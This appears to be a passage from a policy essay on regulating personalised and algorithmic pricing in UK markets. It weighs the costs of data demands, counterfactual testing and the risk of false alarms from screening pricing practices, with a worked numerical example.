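Personalised prices help some people. In the example of shoppers and stayers, an insurer that had to set a single margin would earn most by charging everyone the stayers' £240 and losing all the shoppers. A ban on separate margins would therefore take away an offer that many shoppers wanted, without helping stayers. The UK's insurance ban reduced this risk by tying renewal prices to new business prices, which competition holds down, but a regulator may not find such a benchmark in every market. In its March report, the CMA also credits algorithmic pricing with lower costs and a better match between supply and demand.

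Data demands are expensive too, particularly for small firms, which put the annual cost of reporting under the insurance rules at about nine times the FCA's forecast. Such demands also intrude on customers, because somebody has to record who is bereaved to check whether a system treats bereaved people worse. Counterfactual tests are cheaper and less intrusive, because the firm only has to provide access to its system and the investigator can use invented customers.

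The banking trade body UK Finance (2025) argues that regulators should not add rules for AI agents prematurely, and that supervision should target specific points of real uncertainty so that it doesn't slow down useful products. UK Finance has an interest in the answer because its members would bear the cost of new rules, but a simple calculation of false alarms supports part of its case. If a regulator screened 1,000 pricing practices, 20 of them harmful, and its screen flagged 80% of the harmful ones and 5% of the rest, it would flag 16 harmful practices and 49 harmless ones. Banning everything it flagged would stop about three harmless practices for every harmful one.

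This is a reason not to ban practices early, but a much weaker reason not to investigate them early. If the regulator ran a second test on the 65 flagged practices, with the same error rates as the first and errors independent of it, about 13 harmful practices and two harmless ones would remain. The two tests together would miss seven of the original 20 harmful practices, and the regulator would still depend on a customer, journalist or employee to notice those.
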